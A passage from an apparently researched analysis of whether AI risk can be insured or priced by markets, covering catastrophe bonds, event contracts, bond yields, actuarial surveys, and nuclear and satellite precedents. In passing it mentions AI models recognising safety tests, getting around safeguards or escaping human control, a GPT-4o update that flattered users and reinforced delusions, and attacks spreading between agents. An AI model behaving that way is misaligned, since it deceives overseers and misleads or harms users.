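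Cyber risk resembles AI risk more closely, and the bond market for it is tiny. The insurer Beazley sponsored the first cyber catastrophe bond, for $45 million, in January 2023. According to Trout and colleagues, such bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, use the incident to illustrate basis risk. A contract that paid only after a long outage at a cloud provider, for example, would have paid nothing to an airline whose own computers had crashed. They still think large AI incidents may lead to a market in catastrophe bonds, because these bonds pay out quickly and pass the loss to investors outside the insurance industry.

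### Catastrophe futures in Chicago

A bond is written for one sponsor, while futures are standard contracts that anyone can trade on an exchange, which should make them cheaper and their prices more informative. The Chicago Board of Trade launched catastrophe futures in December 1992, four months after Hurricane Andrew ruined several American insurers.

The exchange's catastrophe futures followed an index of insurers' losses. When a contract ended, the exchange divided the losses that a group of insurers had reported for a quarter by the premiums for the same policies, and multiplied the result by $25,000. Suppose an insurer bought a contract at $2,500, which implied losses of 10% of premiums. If a hurricane pushed losses up to 50% of premiums, the contract would settle at $12,500. The insurer would gain $10,000, and the seller would lose the same amount.

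Few people traded the futures. The index was slow and covered only some insurers, so in 1995 the exchange replaced the futures with options on a broader estimate of the industry's losses, divided by region. The options did somewhat better for a while, but trading had died out by about 2000.

Several things probably contributed. An insurer with most of its policies in one Florida county could lose heavily in a storm that barely moved the index. The contracts also lacked natural sellers like the farmer in the wheat market, since hardly anyone owns something that gains value in a quiet hurricane season and wants to give up that gain. Reinsurance also became cheaper in the second half of the 1990s, and insurers already knew how to use it.

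Catastrophe bonds developed in the same years and lasted. Their sponsors could fit the trigger to their own losses, and the collateral removed doubt about payment. A futures contract on AI losses would have the problems of the earlier catastrophe futures and a new one. Insurers agreed on what a hurricane was and had a firm that counted the damage, but nobody yet publishes a trusted estimate of insured losses from AI.

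### Event contracts on AI

An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens, so it needs no index of losses. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, two large platforms for such contracts, have bet on which company's model will lead a public ranking at the end of a month. Such a bet pays according to which developer is ahead, so it would not help a hospital harmed by a faulty model.

American law makes some contracts on harm difficult to list. Since 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures, has been able to ban event contracts that involve terrorism, war, assassination or other crimes if it finds them contrary to the public interest. In 2024 a federal judge read these categories narrowly and let Kalshi offer contracts on elections. A contract on an accidental AI outage would probably be easier to defend than one on an AI-assisted cyber-attack,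 because the attack is itself a crime.

Such rules exist because a trader might cause the event. An employee who had bought contracts on a failure at his own company could profit by leaving a fault in place. An insurer reduces this danger by paying only people who have suffered a loss. Public disgust can also stop a market from opening. In July 2003 the Pentagon cancelled a planned market in Middle Eastern political events a day after two senators attacked it as betting on terrorism.

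The long wait for payment is another obstacle. Suppose everybody agrees that there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years, and traders could earn 4% a year elsewhere. The right to $1 after a catastrophe is then worth about 7 cents today, and the right to $1 if there is none about 61 cents. Together they are worth 68 cents, but a platform that holds the full dollar until the end has to collect a dollar from the two sides, so neither would want to trade. Some platforms address this by paying interest on the money they hold.

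### What traders can and cannot know

The argument for trusting a market price is that it combines what many different people know. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart on 28 January 1986, shares in Morton Thiokol, which had made its booster rockets, fell by about 12% in one day, while those of the other main contractors fell by about 3%. An official inquiry took months to trace the disaster to a seal in a booster. The share price could reflect the cause before it was published because some people already had good reason to suspect the boosters and others could trade on what they inferred.

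Averaging traders' estimates follows the same arithmetic as pooling losses. Suppose 400 traders estimate the chance of an AI disaster, and each estimate is typically 20 percentage points too high or too low. If their errors are independent, the average will typically be wrong by only one point (20 divided by the square root of 400). But if they all rely on the same misleading safety test, they all make the same error, and the average is still wrong by 20 points no matter how many traders there are.

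A market could gather some of the knowledge about AI that is scattered among people and organizations. One engineer may know that a safeguard failed last week, a cloud company may have noticed strange traffic, and a hospital may have recorded several near misses. But the best-informed people work for the developers, and confidentiality rules or the law may stop them from trading on what they know. If they could trade freely, outsiders would fear losing to them and might leave the market.

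For other dangers, there is little information for a market to gather. A contract has to specify its event in advance, so the unimagined failures that concern Carpenter and colleagues can't have their own price. A broader contract on AI losses above $10 billion from any cause would include them, but its price would still mostly reflect guesses unless the chance to profit led somebody to run a new test.

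A hedge fund with $200 million at stake has a reason to pay for research, as a large insurer does. But the fund profits from that research only if it can trade before others learn the result, and it doesn't gain by making the AI model safer.

### Payouts that nobody can spend

Even perfectly informed traders would misprice some disasters, because a payout is worth nothing to someone who can't spend it. Suppose traders believe there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe, and that banks and markets would still work afterwards in half of those cases. A contract that pays $1 after the catastrophe then has only a 5% chance of being useful.

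The contract's price is slightly above 5 cents, since ordinary money is also useless when markets have collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi (2026) show in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on outcomes where payouts still have value. A safe bond keeps its value in 95% of outcomes, and the contract pays in 5 of those 95 percentage points, so it costs 5.3% as much as a bond that pays $1 on the same date. This ignores any extra people would pay for protection.

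Anyone trying to work backwards from the price has a problem, because quite different beliefs lead to almost the same figure:

| Chance of catastrophe | Chance that markets still work afterwards | Price, compared with a $1 bond |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 5.0 cents |
| 10% | 50% | 5.3 cents |
| 36% | 10% | 5.3 cents |
| 10% | 0% | 0 |

The last row includes human extinction. A price of zero would not mean that traders thought it impossible.

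The price can also be too high. If the catastrophe left survivors so short of money that a dollar was worth three times as much to them as it otherwise would have been, the contract in the second row would cost about 14 cents instead of 5.3. The two distortions move the price in opposite directions, and nobody knows how large either is.

A survey avoids the difficulty because it doesn't have to wait for the outcome. The public scheme that Trout proposes would score experts by comparing their answers with one another, so it could reward them this year for estimates about a disaster that nobody would survive. But the survey would be no better than the experts' knowledge, and they would not be risking their own money.

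### Shares as a hedge

An investor doesn't need a new contract to bet on AI, since shares in AI companies already exist. Whether the shares are a hedge depends on the harm. A worker who fears that AI will take her job might want to own them, because the companies would profit as she lost her salary. A firm that fears a catastrophic accident might want to bet against them.

Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, models a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less than before. Dividends from AI shares rise to 3.2 times their old level, and those from other shares to only 1.2 times. The household also values an extra dollar about three times as much once it is poorer. It should therefore be willing to pay extra for AI shares, much as it would for insurance.

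How much more investors pay for AI shares depends on how likely the advance is. With a 1% chance each year, AI shares cost 26.5 times their dividends and other shares 13.3 times. With a 0.1% chance, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8. If a fifth of these advances also led to human extinction, the figures for a 1% chance would fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because shares can't compensate anyone in that case.

Suppose a worker who spends $60,000 a year holds $10,000 of AI shares. If the share price rose in line with dividends, she would gain $22,000, enough to offset a 25% cut in her spending for about a year and a half. To be protected for decades, she would need far more shares than most workers can afford. Chen adds that much of the gain would go to founders and private investors, or to companies that don't exist yet, whose shares the public can't buy.

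AI agents generated almost all of the paper from Chen's outline. In a preface he wrote himself, Chen warns that one result, about when households would block AI that benefits society overall, is incorrect as written, though it holds without extinction risk. The hedging argument doesn't depend on that result. But high prices for AI shares are weak evidence that people are buying them as protection, because the same prices would result if investors expected large profits.

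### What interest rates might reveal

Share prices are also hard to interpret because hopes of growth raise them and fears of disaster lower them. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, prefer real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates as a signal. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years or to have died by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates, so expecting either outcome should raise real rates.

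A standard simplified formula puts the real interest rate at about δ + x + γg, where δ (delta) is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and γ (gamma) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. If δ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would raise it to 8%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use to define a successful AI transformation, would instead raise it to 31%. Since both futures raise the rate, a trader can't work out from a high rate alone which one the market expects.

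In an online post that they later developed into a paper, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. If markets were wrong, an investor could profit by betting against long-term bonds. A bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs about $74 at a real yield of 1% and about $41 at 3%, so the investor would gain about $33 if other investors changed their minds and the yield rose from 1% to 3%. If AI were going to cause extinction, the other investors would have to change their minds early enough for the winner to spend the money.

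Recent evidence makes both the trade and the signal look less reliable. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which leading developers released major models. Yields on long-term US government bonds fell around these dates, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. When yields fall that much, a bond that makes its only payment in 20 years rises in price by about 2%, so a trader who had bet on rising rates would have lost money.

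The falls came mainly around 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. The pattern held up in most of the checks that Andrews and Farboodi ran, such as leaving out any one release, although one test found no significant effect over the longer window. This is fair evidence that investors react to AI news, but it is much less clear what they conclude from it. In a simple model, the fall at an average release would mean either that investors expected consumption to grow about 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or that they put the yearly chance of an extreme outcome about 0.1 percentage points lower. Such an outcome could be extinction, or abundance so great that money no longer mattered.

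Other models support the opposite reading. Caleb Maresca of New York University argues that AI could lower interest rates while making the economy grow much faster (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In his model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate still falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in models like his, AI moves wealth to people who own risky assets, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. They also consider whether AI might make government debt safer by improving the government's finances.

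So a fall in yields could mean that investors expect slower growth, faster growth with unequal gains, or a smaller chance of disaster. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right. An insurer therefore could not get the odds of an AI catastrophe even from the bond market, one of the largest and most closely watched markets in the world.

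## Whether unknown odds have stopped insurers in practice

An insurer that can't estimate the odds of an AI loss from claims records, safety tests or market prices can refuse the risk, cap its coverage, or set a price without knowing whether it is high enough. Gen Re recommends caps and exclusions. Others argue that insurers always price with some ignorance, and expect them to charge a higher premium instead. Researchers have asked insurance professionals to price hypothetical risks since the 1980s, and the early insurance of nuclear reactors and satellites shows how the industry handled real ones.

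### Actuaries and a computer warranty

Hogarth and Kunreuther (1989), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Insurance*, asked professional actuaries and other economically sophisticated people to price insurance as sellers and as buyers. For unlikely losses, vague odds raised the prices buyers would pay, but raised the prices sellers wanted by more. This can prevent a sale even if neither side refuses to trade. Suppose a firm would pay up to $1,500 for a policy that an insurer would sell for $1,200. If vague odds raise the firm's maximum to $1,700 and the insurer's minimum to $2,000, no price is acceptable to both.

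A second study, *Pricing Insurance and Warranties* (Hogarth and Kunreuther, 1992), had actuaries advise a computer manufacturer on the price of a warranty. The figures here come from *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure* (Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros, 1993). The questionnaire went to 1,165 members of an American actuarial society, and 463 returned usable answers. The warranty covered 100,000 computers against the failure of a part that cost $100 to repair. Each actuary gave one price for a well-established chance of failure and another for an uncertain one. The failures were either independent or perfectly correlated, in which case all the parts would fail or none would.

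| Best estimate of the chance of failure | Independent, known odds | Independent, vague odds | All or none, known odds | All or none, vague odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (expected cost $0.10) | $0.11 | $0.50 | $0.10 | $1.00 |
| 1% (expected cost $1) | $1.05 | $2.00 | $1.22 | $11.11 |
| 10% (expected cost $10) | $10.00 | $12.50 | $12.50 | $25.00 |

These are median prices per computer, each from 14 to 22 actuaries. If failures are independent, a careful insurer has good reason to charge more for vague odds, because all the warranties share the unknown failure rate and pooling can't remove that ignorance. If the parts fail all together or not at all, the warranties amount to a single bet, and a vague 1% gives the same odds as a firm 1%. The price should then be the same, but the actuaries charged nine times as much when the odds were vague. Their price of $11 would be fair if the part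 had an 11% chance of failing, so some of them may have suspected that the 1% estimate was too low.

Notes on the questionnaires show that some actuaries adjusted for unknown odds with simple multiplication. For a loss of $100,000 with a vague 1% chance, one actuary multiplied the expected loss of $1,000 by 100/70 and rounded up to $1,450. Another charged the expected loss of $35,000 when the odds were known, and multiplied it by a confidence factor of 1.25 when they weren't.

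Six actuaries, only about 1% of those who replied, wrote that they would refuse to insure the risks at all. All six had received versions of the questionnaire with vague odds, which fits the view that ignorance of the odds can stop insurers from offering cover. The true share of actuaries who would refuse may be higher, because they had little reason to fill in a questionnaire about the price.

### Underwriters and reinsurers

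Actuaries recommend a price, but underwriters decide whether to sell. Kunreuther and colleagues also surveyed underwriters at 43 insurance companies, who priced insurance against a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The expected loss was $10,000 each time, and the quotes left out expenses and profit.

| Risk | Odds and loss known | Odds vague | Size of loss vague | Both vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
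| Unnamed | $15,900 | $24,400 | $17,900 | $27,000 |
| Earthquake damage to a factory | $19,600 | $23,300 | $23,800 | $29,400 |
| Leak from an underground tank | $17,500 | $27,000 | $24,400 | $32,300 |

Vague odds raised these prices by between 20% and 50%, far less than the ninefold increase for the warranty. The final price could rise further, because an underwriter may add a surcharge for vague odds without knowing that the actuary has already added one. If each adds 50%, the customer pays 125% more.

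Reinsurers' answers showed the same pattern, though only 123 of the 1,390 whom Kunreuther and colleagues approached sent usable ones. One scenario was a defective batch of products, where, as with a faulty AI model, one mistake reaches many customers. The reinsurers said they would charge about 1.7 times the expected loss when the odds and the loss were known, and 3.4 times when both were vague.

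Because so few replied, Kunreuther and colleagues also interviewed reinsurance underwriters, and the preliminary results are probably the most useful finding for AI. The underwriters would usually sell cover at a higher price if experts disagreed about the odds or the risk was merely unfamiliar. They tended to decline at any price if they thought someone was withholding important information, or if they couldn't tell how good their information was. If an AI model can recognise a safety test, an insurer can't tell how good the test results are. On this evidence, a wide range of honest estimates would make AI cover more expensive, while doubts about the tests could stop insurers from selling it.

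### Vague estimates and experts who disagree

Cabantous (2007) surveyed 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries for *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*. The actuaries quoted higher premiums when forecasts were imprecise than when the odds were known, and still higher premiums when experts contradicted each other.

*Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?* (Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues, 2011) repeated the comparison with 80 American insurance professionals, of whom 52 were actuaries and only three were underwriters. The participants imagined insuring 1,000 homes against fire, flood or hurricane, with a claim of $100,000 for each badly damaged home. Two modelling firms supplied the annual odds. In one version, both firms said 1%. In another, they agreed on a range from 0.5% to 2%. In the third, one firm confidently said 0.5% and the other 2%.

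The average premium was $1,281 for the firm 1%, $1,596 for the shared range and $1,668 for the disagreement. These are geometric means, which give less weight to very high answers. The small gap between range and disagreement could easily be chance, so the study did not clearly replicate the French result. Insurers wanted more for disagreement than for a shared range when covering floods and hurricanes but less when covering fires, and only the fire difference was statistically significant. They gave the lowest premium they would accept and were not asked whether they would refuse cover.

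The participants' views of the two modelling firms depended on the hazard. For fire, all 26 people who saw matching estimates thought the firms were competent, compared with 15 of the 25 who saw conflicting ones. For hurricanes, about half of those who saw matching estimates found something unusual about the estimates. Insurers seem to expect experts to agree only where there are good records, so they might not think less of AI experts for disagreeing.

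Some of the extra charge reflects a higher expected loss rather than a dislike of vague odds. Someone who gives 0.5% and 2% equal weight gets an average of 1.25%, which raises the expected loss per home from $1,000 to $1,250. That alone could explain the rise from $1,281 to $1,596. Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this, but they used an expected loss of $1,125 where their own figures give $1,250. The medians still show an effect when the correct figure is used. The median premium equalled the expected loss for the firm 1%, but was $250 above it for the shared range and $675 above it for the disagreement. However, 23 of the 80 participants charged nothing extra for either kind of ambiguity.

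Solvency rules offer another explanation. *Ambiguity and Insurance* (Dietz and Walker, 2019) models an insurer that maximises profit but has to keep its chance of ruin below a set level. The wider the range of risk estimates, the more capital the insurer may need. Suppose it covers 1,000 homes that burn down independently, with each claim costing $100,000, and wants enough money to pay claims in all but the worst year in 200. If each home has a 1% chance of burning down in a year, the insurer needs $1.9 million, enough for 19 claims. If the chance might be 2% and the insurer prepares for that, it needs $3.2 million.

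Premiums equal to the expected loss would raise $1 million in the first case and $1.25 million in the second, using the average estimate of 1.25%. Investors would have to supply the rest. If they want a return of 10% a year, they add $90 to the cost of each policy in the first case and $195 in the second. The price is then $1,090 in the first case and $1,445 in the second. That difference of about a third is close to the increases in the American experiment.

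### What invented contracts leave out

Nobody who answered these surveys stood to lose money, and none of the risks involved AI. The losses ranged from a $100 repair to a $1 million claim, and in the American experiment the highest probability was only four times the lowest. An underwriter who adds 30% to the premium when the chance of a loss is between 0.5% and 2% might respond quite differently when it is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million.

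The participants also had no competitors. In a 1989 laboratory experiment, Colin Camerer and Howard Kunreuther let people trade insurance by auction, and the price for vague odds tended towards the price for known odds. Competition could therefore shrink the extra charge. It could also shrink the charge too far, because the insurer that most underestimates the risk will offer the lowest price and win the customer.

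In the 1980s the United States had about 1.5 million regulated underground tanks for fuel and chemicals. The law required their owners to show that they could pay for leaks, but few insurers would cover the tanks. An insurance consultant explained to Congress that "it is an unknown risk and we really don't know what to expect" (quoted by Kunreuther and colleagues). *The Role of Actuaries and Underwriters in Insuring Ambiguous Risks* (1989) also attributes the industry's refusal to insure pollution liability to ambiguity.

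Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, though. The government estimated that at least a quarter of the tanks were already leaking, and a major leak could cost more than $1 million, so the tanks would have been an expensive risk even for an insurer that knew the odds. State funds took over at about a tenth of the price insurers would have charged, but they could also draw on taxes on petrol distributors, so their prices don't show that the insurers were overcharging. An inspection cost only about $1,000, so finding out a tank's condition was cheap compared with the possible loss.

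### Nuclear power

American insurers began to cover commercial reactors in 1957 with no record of accidents to work from. In a government study that year, experts' estimates of the annual chance of a major release of radiation from a large reactor ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. Insurers pooled their money to offer $60 million of cover per plant and left larger losses to the scheme Congress set up under the Price-Anderson Act. Hogarth and Kunreuther (1992) count nuclear accidents among the risks that private insurers failed to cover, partly because of ambiguity. But insurers did price the first $60 million of cover when experts' estimates differed by a factor of 10,000.

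With no claims to average, the insurers set their first premiums by judgement. They also held back a large part of each premium and promised to return it after ten years if losses stayed low, so neither side had to know in 1957 how safe reactors would prove. Suppose a plant paid $400,000 a year, of which $300,000 went into this reserve. Its cover would have cost only $100,000 a year if reactors proved safe, and the insurer would already have the reserve to draw on if they didn't.

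The main evidence that nuclear premiums were accurate is that the insurers' estimate of one serious accident in 400 reactor-years held up better than the government's estimate of one in 20,000. According to Trout, a 1981 study inferred the insurers' figure from the premiums they charged.

The accident record fits the insurers' rate up to 1979 but not since. American power reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years when one partly melted down at Three Mile Island that year. At the government's rate, there was a 2.5% chance of such an accident by then. But American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another meltdown. At the insurers' rate, about ten would be expected, and the chance of none is about 1 in 22,000. Plants became safer after 1979, partly because of what operators learned from the accident, so the insurers may have been right about the reactors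 of their day.

A premium also includes a loading, an amount added on top of expected claims, so it is hard to infer from the price what odds the insurers believed. If they marked up vague odds as steeply as the actuaries did for the warranty, they would have charged a price that implied 1 in 400 while believing the odds were about 1 in 3,600, and their apparent accuracy could have been luck.

Insurers seem to have been better at comparing plants. Trout reports that their inspection ratings agree with the regulator's reports and with a safety index that the industry usually keeps private. So several groups of experts saw the same strengths and weaknesses, but there have been too few accidents to check whether any of them could predict one.

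Over the years, nuclear insurers have passed less of their risk to reinsurers, which suggests growing confidence. But despite decades of profit, they have not raised the maximum they will pay for one accident by more than inflation. The $60 million they offered in 1957 would be worth roughly $700 million today, and they now offer about $500 million. They still cap their cover, as Gen Re recommends, as well as charging a premium for the risk.

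Engineering knowledge could partly replace claims data because reactors are made of parts that have their own failure records. If a pump fails once in 1,000 starts and its backup once in 100, both fail about once in 100,000 starts, provided that no single cause disables both. The method can still miss how people respond to a failure. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and operators misread the situation and cut back the cooling water.

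Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers of frontier AI to model the causes of accidents too. They would have fewer failure rates to work from, because the numbers inside an AI model have no individual failure rates that could be combined into the probability that the model will deceive its user. An insurer could still estimate how often the safeguards around the model fail, such as how often a human reviewer misses a bad instruction or a permission check doesn't work. Those estimates would help with a company's AI agent, but much less with a model capable of getting around the safeguards.

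### Satellites

Kunreuther and colleagues give satellites as an example of a risk with vague odds and a known loss. An insurer may not know how likely a rocket is to fail, but it knows what the satellite is worth.

Insurers took on the risk of satellites in stages. In 1965 Lloyd's of London covered Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite, but only against damage before the launch. In 1968 insurers began to cover launches too, starting with the Intelsat III satellites. In December 1979 they lost about $77 million on a single satellite, Satcom 3. In February 1984 two more, Westar 6 and Palapa B2, failed to reach their proper orbits after a space shuttle released them, which cost insurers about $180 million. Astronauts brought both back that November, and the insurers later sold them.

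Premiums for a launch rose from below 10% of the insured value at the start of the 1980s to 20% or more by the middle of the decade. Some insurers left the market, and others, including the reinsurer Swiss Re in 2019, left after later runs of losses. Insurers had plainly started with the wrong price, and their mistake made cover more expensive and harder to get, but the market has survived each run of losses.

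Insurers could recover because launches fail often enough for them to learn from the failures. At a premium of 8%, an insurer breaks even if about one launch in 12 fails, and at 20% if one in five does. Thirty launches would produce two or three failures at the lower rate and six at the higher one, so a few years of launches give a fair idea of the right price. Insurers used engineers' knowledge of rockets and satellites to help set their opening prices, then corrected those prices as claims came in.

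Ordinary AI errors have much in common with satellite failures. A retailer's chatbot makes mistakes often enough to measure, and a policy limit caps the insurer's loss. A new version of a model makes the old record a less reliable guide, just as a new rocket does. But a rocket's failure is usually obvious within hours, while a model's bias or subtle errors may go unnoticed for months.

### Dangers that insurers had not priced at all

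Trout concludes from several such cases that insurers cope fairly well with dangers they recognise, even when the odds are uncertain, but fail badly with those they haven't considered. In one of his examples, COVID-19, life insurers had planned for pandemics and came through fairly well. Business interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns, and some wrongly thought their policies excluded pandemics.

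His other main example is terrorism, which American insurers covered in ordinary policies at no extra charge before the September 2001 attacks. It fits his distinction less well, because earlier attacks had already cost insurers hundreds of millions of dollars. They knew about the danger but had not imagined its scale.

Insurers' reaction to the September 11 attacks is some of the best evidence on whether unknown odds stop them from offering cover, because real money was at stake. Before the attacks, O'Hare airport in Chicago paid $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover. Afterwards it paid $6.9 million for $150 million. Trout calculates that the price per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. At the old price, an insurer would break even with one total loss every 6,000 years, and at the new price with one every 22 years. Nobody had a reliable estimate of the odds before or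 after the attacks. Insurers raised the price and also lowered the cap, so the episode partly supports both sides of the question.

### Results that would favour one view

If insurers refused to cover a small loss unrelated to their other risks, that would be good evidence that unknown odds can't be priced. Suppose a firm asked 20 insurers for $1 million of cover against a kind of AI failure that has never happened, and that could not affect their other customers at the same time. If nearly all declined at any price, the likely reason would be ignorance of the odds. If most quoted premiums of 10% or 20% of the limit, they would be treating the failure much as they treated satellites.

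Trout and colleagues call scores from performance tests "quasi-actuarial" data, meaning that insurers could use them in place of claims. They also report that the length of task an AI agent can complete unaided is doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, if an insurer takes a year to settle a claim, newer agents can by then handle tasks about eight times as long. Researchers could send underwriters the same application with and without an independent test report. If underwriters offered quotes only when they had the report, a lack of trustworthy information would have been the obstacle. If they trusted the report but still offered only small limits, something other than ignorance would be limiting the cover.

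Trout and colleagues also think AI policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on shared data, standards and tests. Such policies would be weak evidence for their view if they excluded failures of the underlying foundation models, as Trout and colleagues now advise, because insurers would still not be covering the losses whose odds they know least. A few profitable years would also prove little, as with the government's nuclear guarantee. How insurers respond to the first large AI loss would be more informative. If they doubled their prices and kept selling, AI would resemble satellites in 1984, whereas a lasting refusal to sell at any price would support Gen Re's view.

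## Losses too large, too connected or too final to insure

Even if researchers knew the exact odds of every AI failure, insurers would still struggle with a loss bigger than their capital, a single failure that hit most of their customers, or a disaster for which no payment could compensate anybody. They could probably cover many other losses that they now refuse, because they would no longer need to charge extra when estimates were vague or worry that a test had misled them.

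### More money than insurers have

Trout and colleagues call a catastrophe "societal-scale" if it would cost more than about $50 billion. Their examples include AI-enabled bioterrorism, the collapse of critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. They expect private insurers to cover virtually nothing above that threshold. They expect limited cover below it, because losses in the low tens of billions would strain insurers but remain within their means.

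Insurers pay unexpected losses out of capital, the money they hold beyond what they need for expected claims. The broker Aon estimated that the world's reinsurers had about $715 billion of capital at the end of 2024. American property and liability insurers had roughly $1.1 trillion, although some companies appear in both figures.

| Event | Loss to the United States, from Trout and colleagues | Compared with the world's reinsurance capital |
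|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike failure, 2024 | Tens of billions of dollars | A few per cent or more |
| Threshold for a societal-scale loss | $50 billion | 7% |
| Attacks of 11 September 2001 | About $150 billion | 21% |
| COVID-19 | About $20 trillion | 28 times as large |

These are losses to the whole economy, and insurers would owe only part of them. The COVID-19 figure is also uncertain. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites an estimate of $16 trillion, but even that is more than 20 times the reinsurers' capital.

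The insurance industry has enough capital to cover some losses above the $50 billion line. It absorbed Hurricane Ian, which cost insurers an estimated $50–65 billion in 2022. But insurers had models of Florida hurricanes, had collected premiums for them for decades, and had spread the cost around the world through reinsurance. The same capital also has to cover earthquakes and fires, so few insurers would risk much of it on one AI developer.

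Better knowledge would help most near this line. Suppose everyone agreed that a $50 billion AI disaster had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year. The expected loss would be $50 million a year. If investors wanted an extra 5% a year for putting up the $50 billion, that would add $2.5 billion. Five frontier developers could split the bill at about $500 million each, which the richest of them could afford. They might not choose to buy the cover, because it would mostly protect other people, but a law could require it.

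For a $20 trillion loss, the same calculation gives $1 trillion a year, far more than the frontier developers earn. Knowing the odds would not make that loss insurable, because no private group has $20 trillion to set aside.

### Many customers, few suppliers

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of the market for foundation models, according to Trout and colleagues, so at least one of them must supply more than a quarter. If an insurer's 10,000 customers mirrored the market, at least 2,667 of them would depend on the same company.

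Suppose the insurer knows that this company has a 1% chance each year of a failure that costs each of those customers $1 million. The expected loss is about $27 million a year, but the insurer will pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $2.7 billion in the other. The variance formula for pooled policies assumed that losses were independent once the insurer knew the failure rate, and a shared failure breaks that assumption. Learning more would let the insurer correct a wrong price, but it would not make the losses any less connected.

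Firms that rely on the same model can suffer a shared failure without an outage. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later after many users found that the model flattered them and reinforced their delusions. A supplier could also change many firms' risks at once by retiring a model they rely on. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on, so a failure at one of them could stop models from several developers.

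Some weaknesses may affect every supplier. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that get past the safeguards of many models, and hidden instructions that spread from one AI agent to another. Trout and colleagues say that none of these attacks has yet caused a major loss, and that developers limit the danger by fixing faults quickly. They also expect interactions among large numbers of agents to cause some losses, much as trading programs have set off sudden crashes in share prices.

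A single supplier is less dangerous than its market share suggests, because each supplier runs several families of models, which fail in different ways, and most firms that build AI applications keep a backup from another supplier ready. The backup works well if the first model stops answering, but it is much less useful if that model starts giving plausible wrong answers, because nobody knows to switch.

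Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few foundation models the clearest new problem for AI insurers. They cite Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers might absorb a very large loss at one customer, but could not readily price a supplier's mistake that created "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". He describes this as a pricing problem, but even at the right price, somebody would need to have the $2.7 billion available.

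### When pooling makes the worst loss bigger

Pooling can fail even if losses are independent when they have a heavy tail, meaning that very large losses are rare, but not rare enough to ignore. Statisticians often describe such tails with a power law, in which the chance of a loss above x is proportional to 1/x^α. The exponent α (alpha) measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If α is 2, a loss ten times as large is 100 times less likely, but if α is 0.8, it is only about six times less likely.

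When an insurer pools n independent risks of this kind, an extreme total nearly always comes from one enormous loss. The chance that the total exceeds a very high amount x is therefore about n times the chance that a single risk does, which is proportional to n/x^α. To keep that chance the same as n grows, x must grow in proportion to n^(1/α). The extreme loss per policy, x/n, is then proportional to n^(1/α − 1).

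| α | How much rarer a loss ten times as large is | Extreme loss per policy after pooling 100 risks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 times | One tenth |
| 1.25 | 18 times | Two fifths |
| 1 | 10 times | Unchanged |
| 0.8 | 6 times | About three times as large |

(If α is above 1, the last column refers to the part of the loss above the average.)

If α is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite in theory, so no premium could match it. In practice, the world's limited wealth keeps the average finite, but it then depends mostly on the largest possible loss, and insurers have the least experience of losses that size. Even if an insurer knew α exactly, adding risks would still make its worst year worse.

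It isn't clear that AI losses have tails this heavy. Trout and colleagues warn that they could if nobody works to control the worst cases. Evidence from cyber risk is mixed. *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) estimated an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose details were lost in a data breach. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that a distribution with a thinner tail fitted such breaches well. Both papers counted records, and the cost of a breach may not rise in proportion to the number of records lost. There have been too few large AI losses to estimate α.

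Heavy tails can also stop a market from forming even when insurers together have enough capital. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) call this a nondiversification trap in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*. In their model, an insurer's owners can lose only what they have invested. An insurer that takes on a few heavy-tailed risks may be worse off than if it had taken none, even though all insurers could be better off if they shared a very large number of such risks. No insurer wants to go first, so the paper suggests that a central agency might have to coordinate them.

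Policy limits change the result because they cut off the tail. Suppose each policy produces one claim a year of at least $1 million, with α equal to 0.8, and an insurer wants enough money for all but the worst year in 200. The amount it needs per policy depends heavily on the limit:

| Policy limit | Money needed for one policy | Money needed per policy with five |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | About $750 million | About $1.1 billion |
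| $100 million | $100 million | About $40 million |

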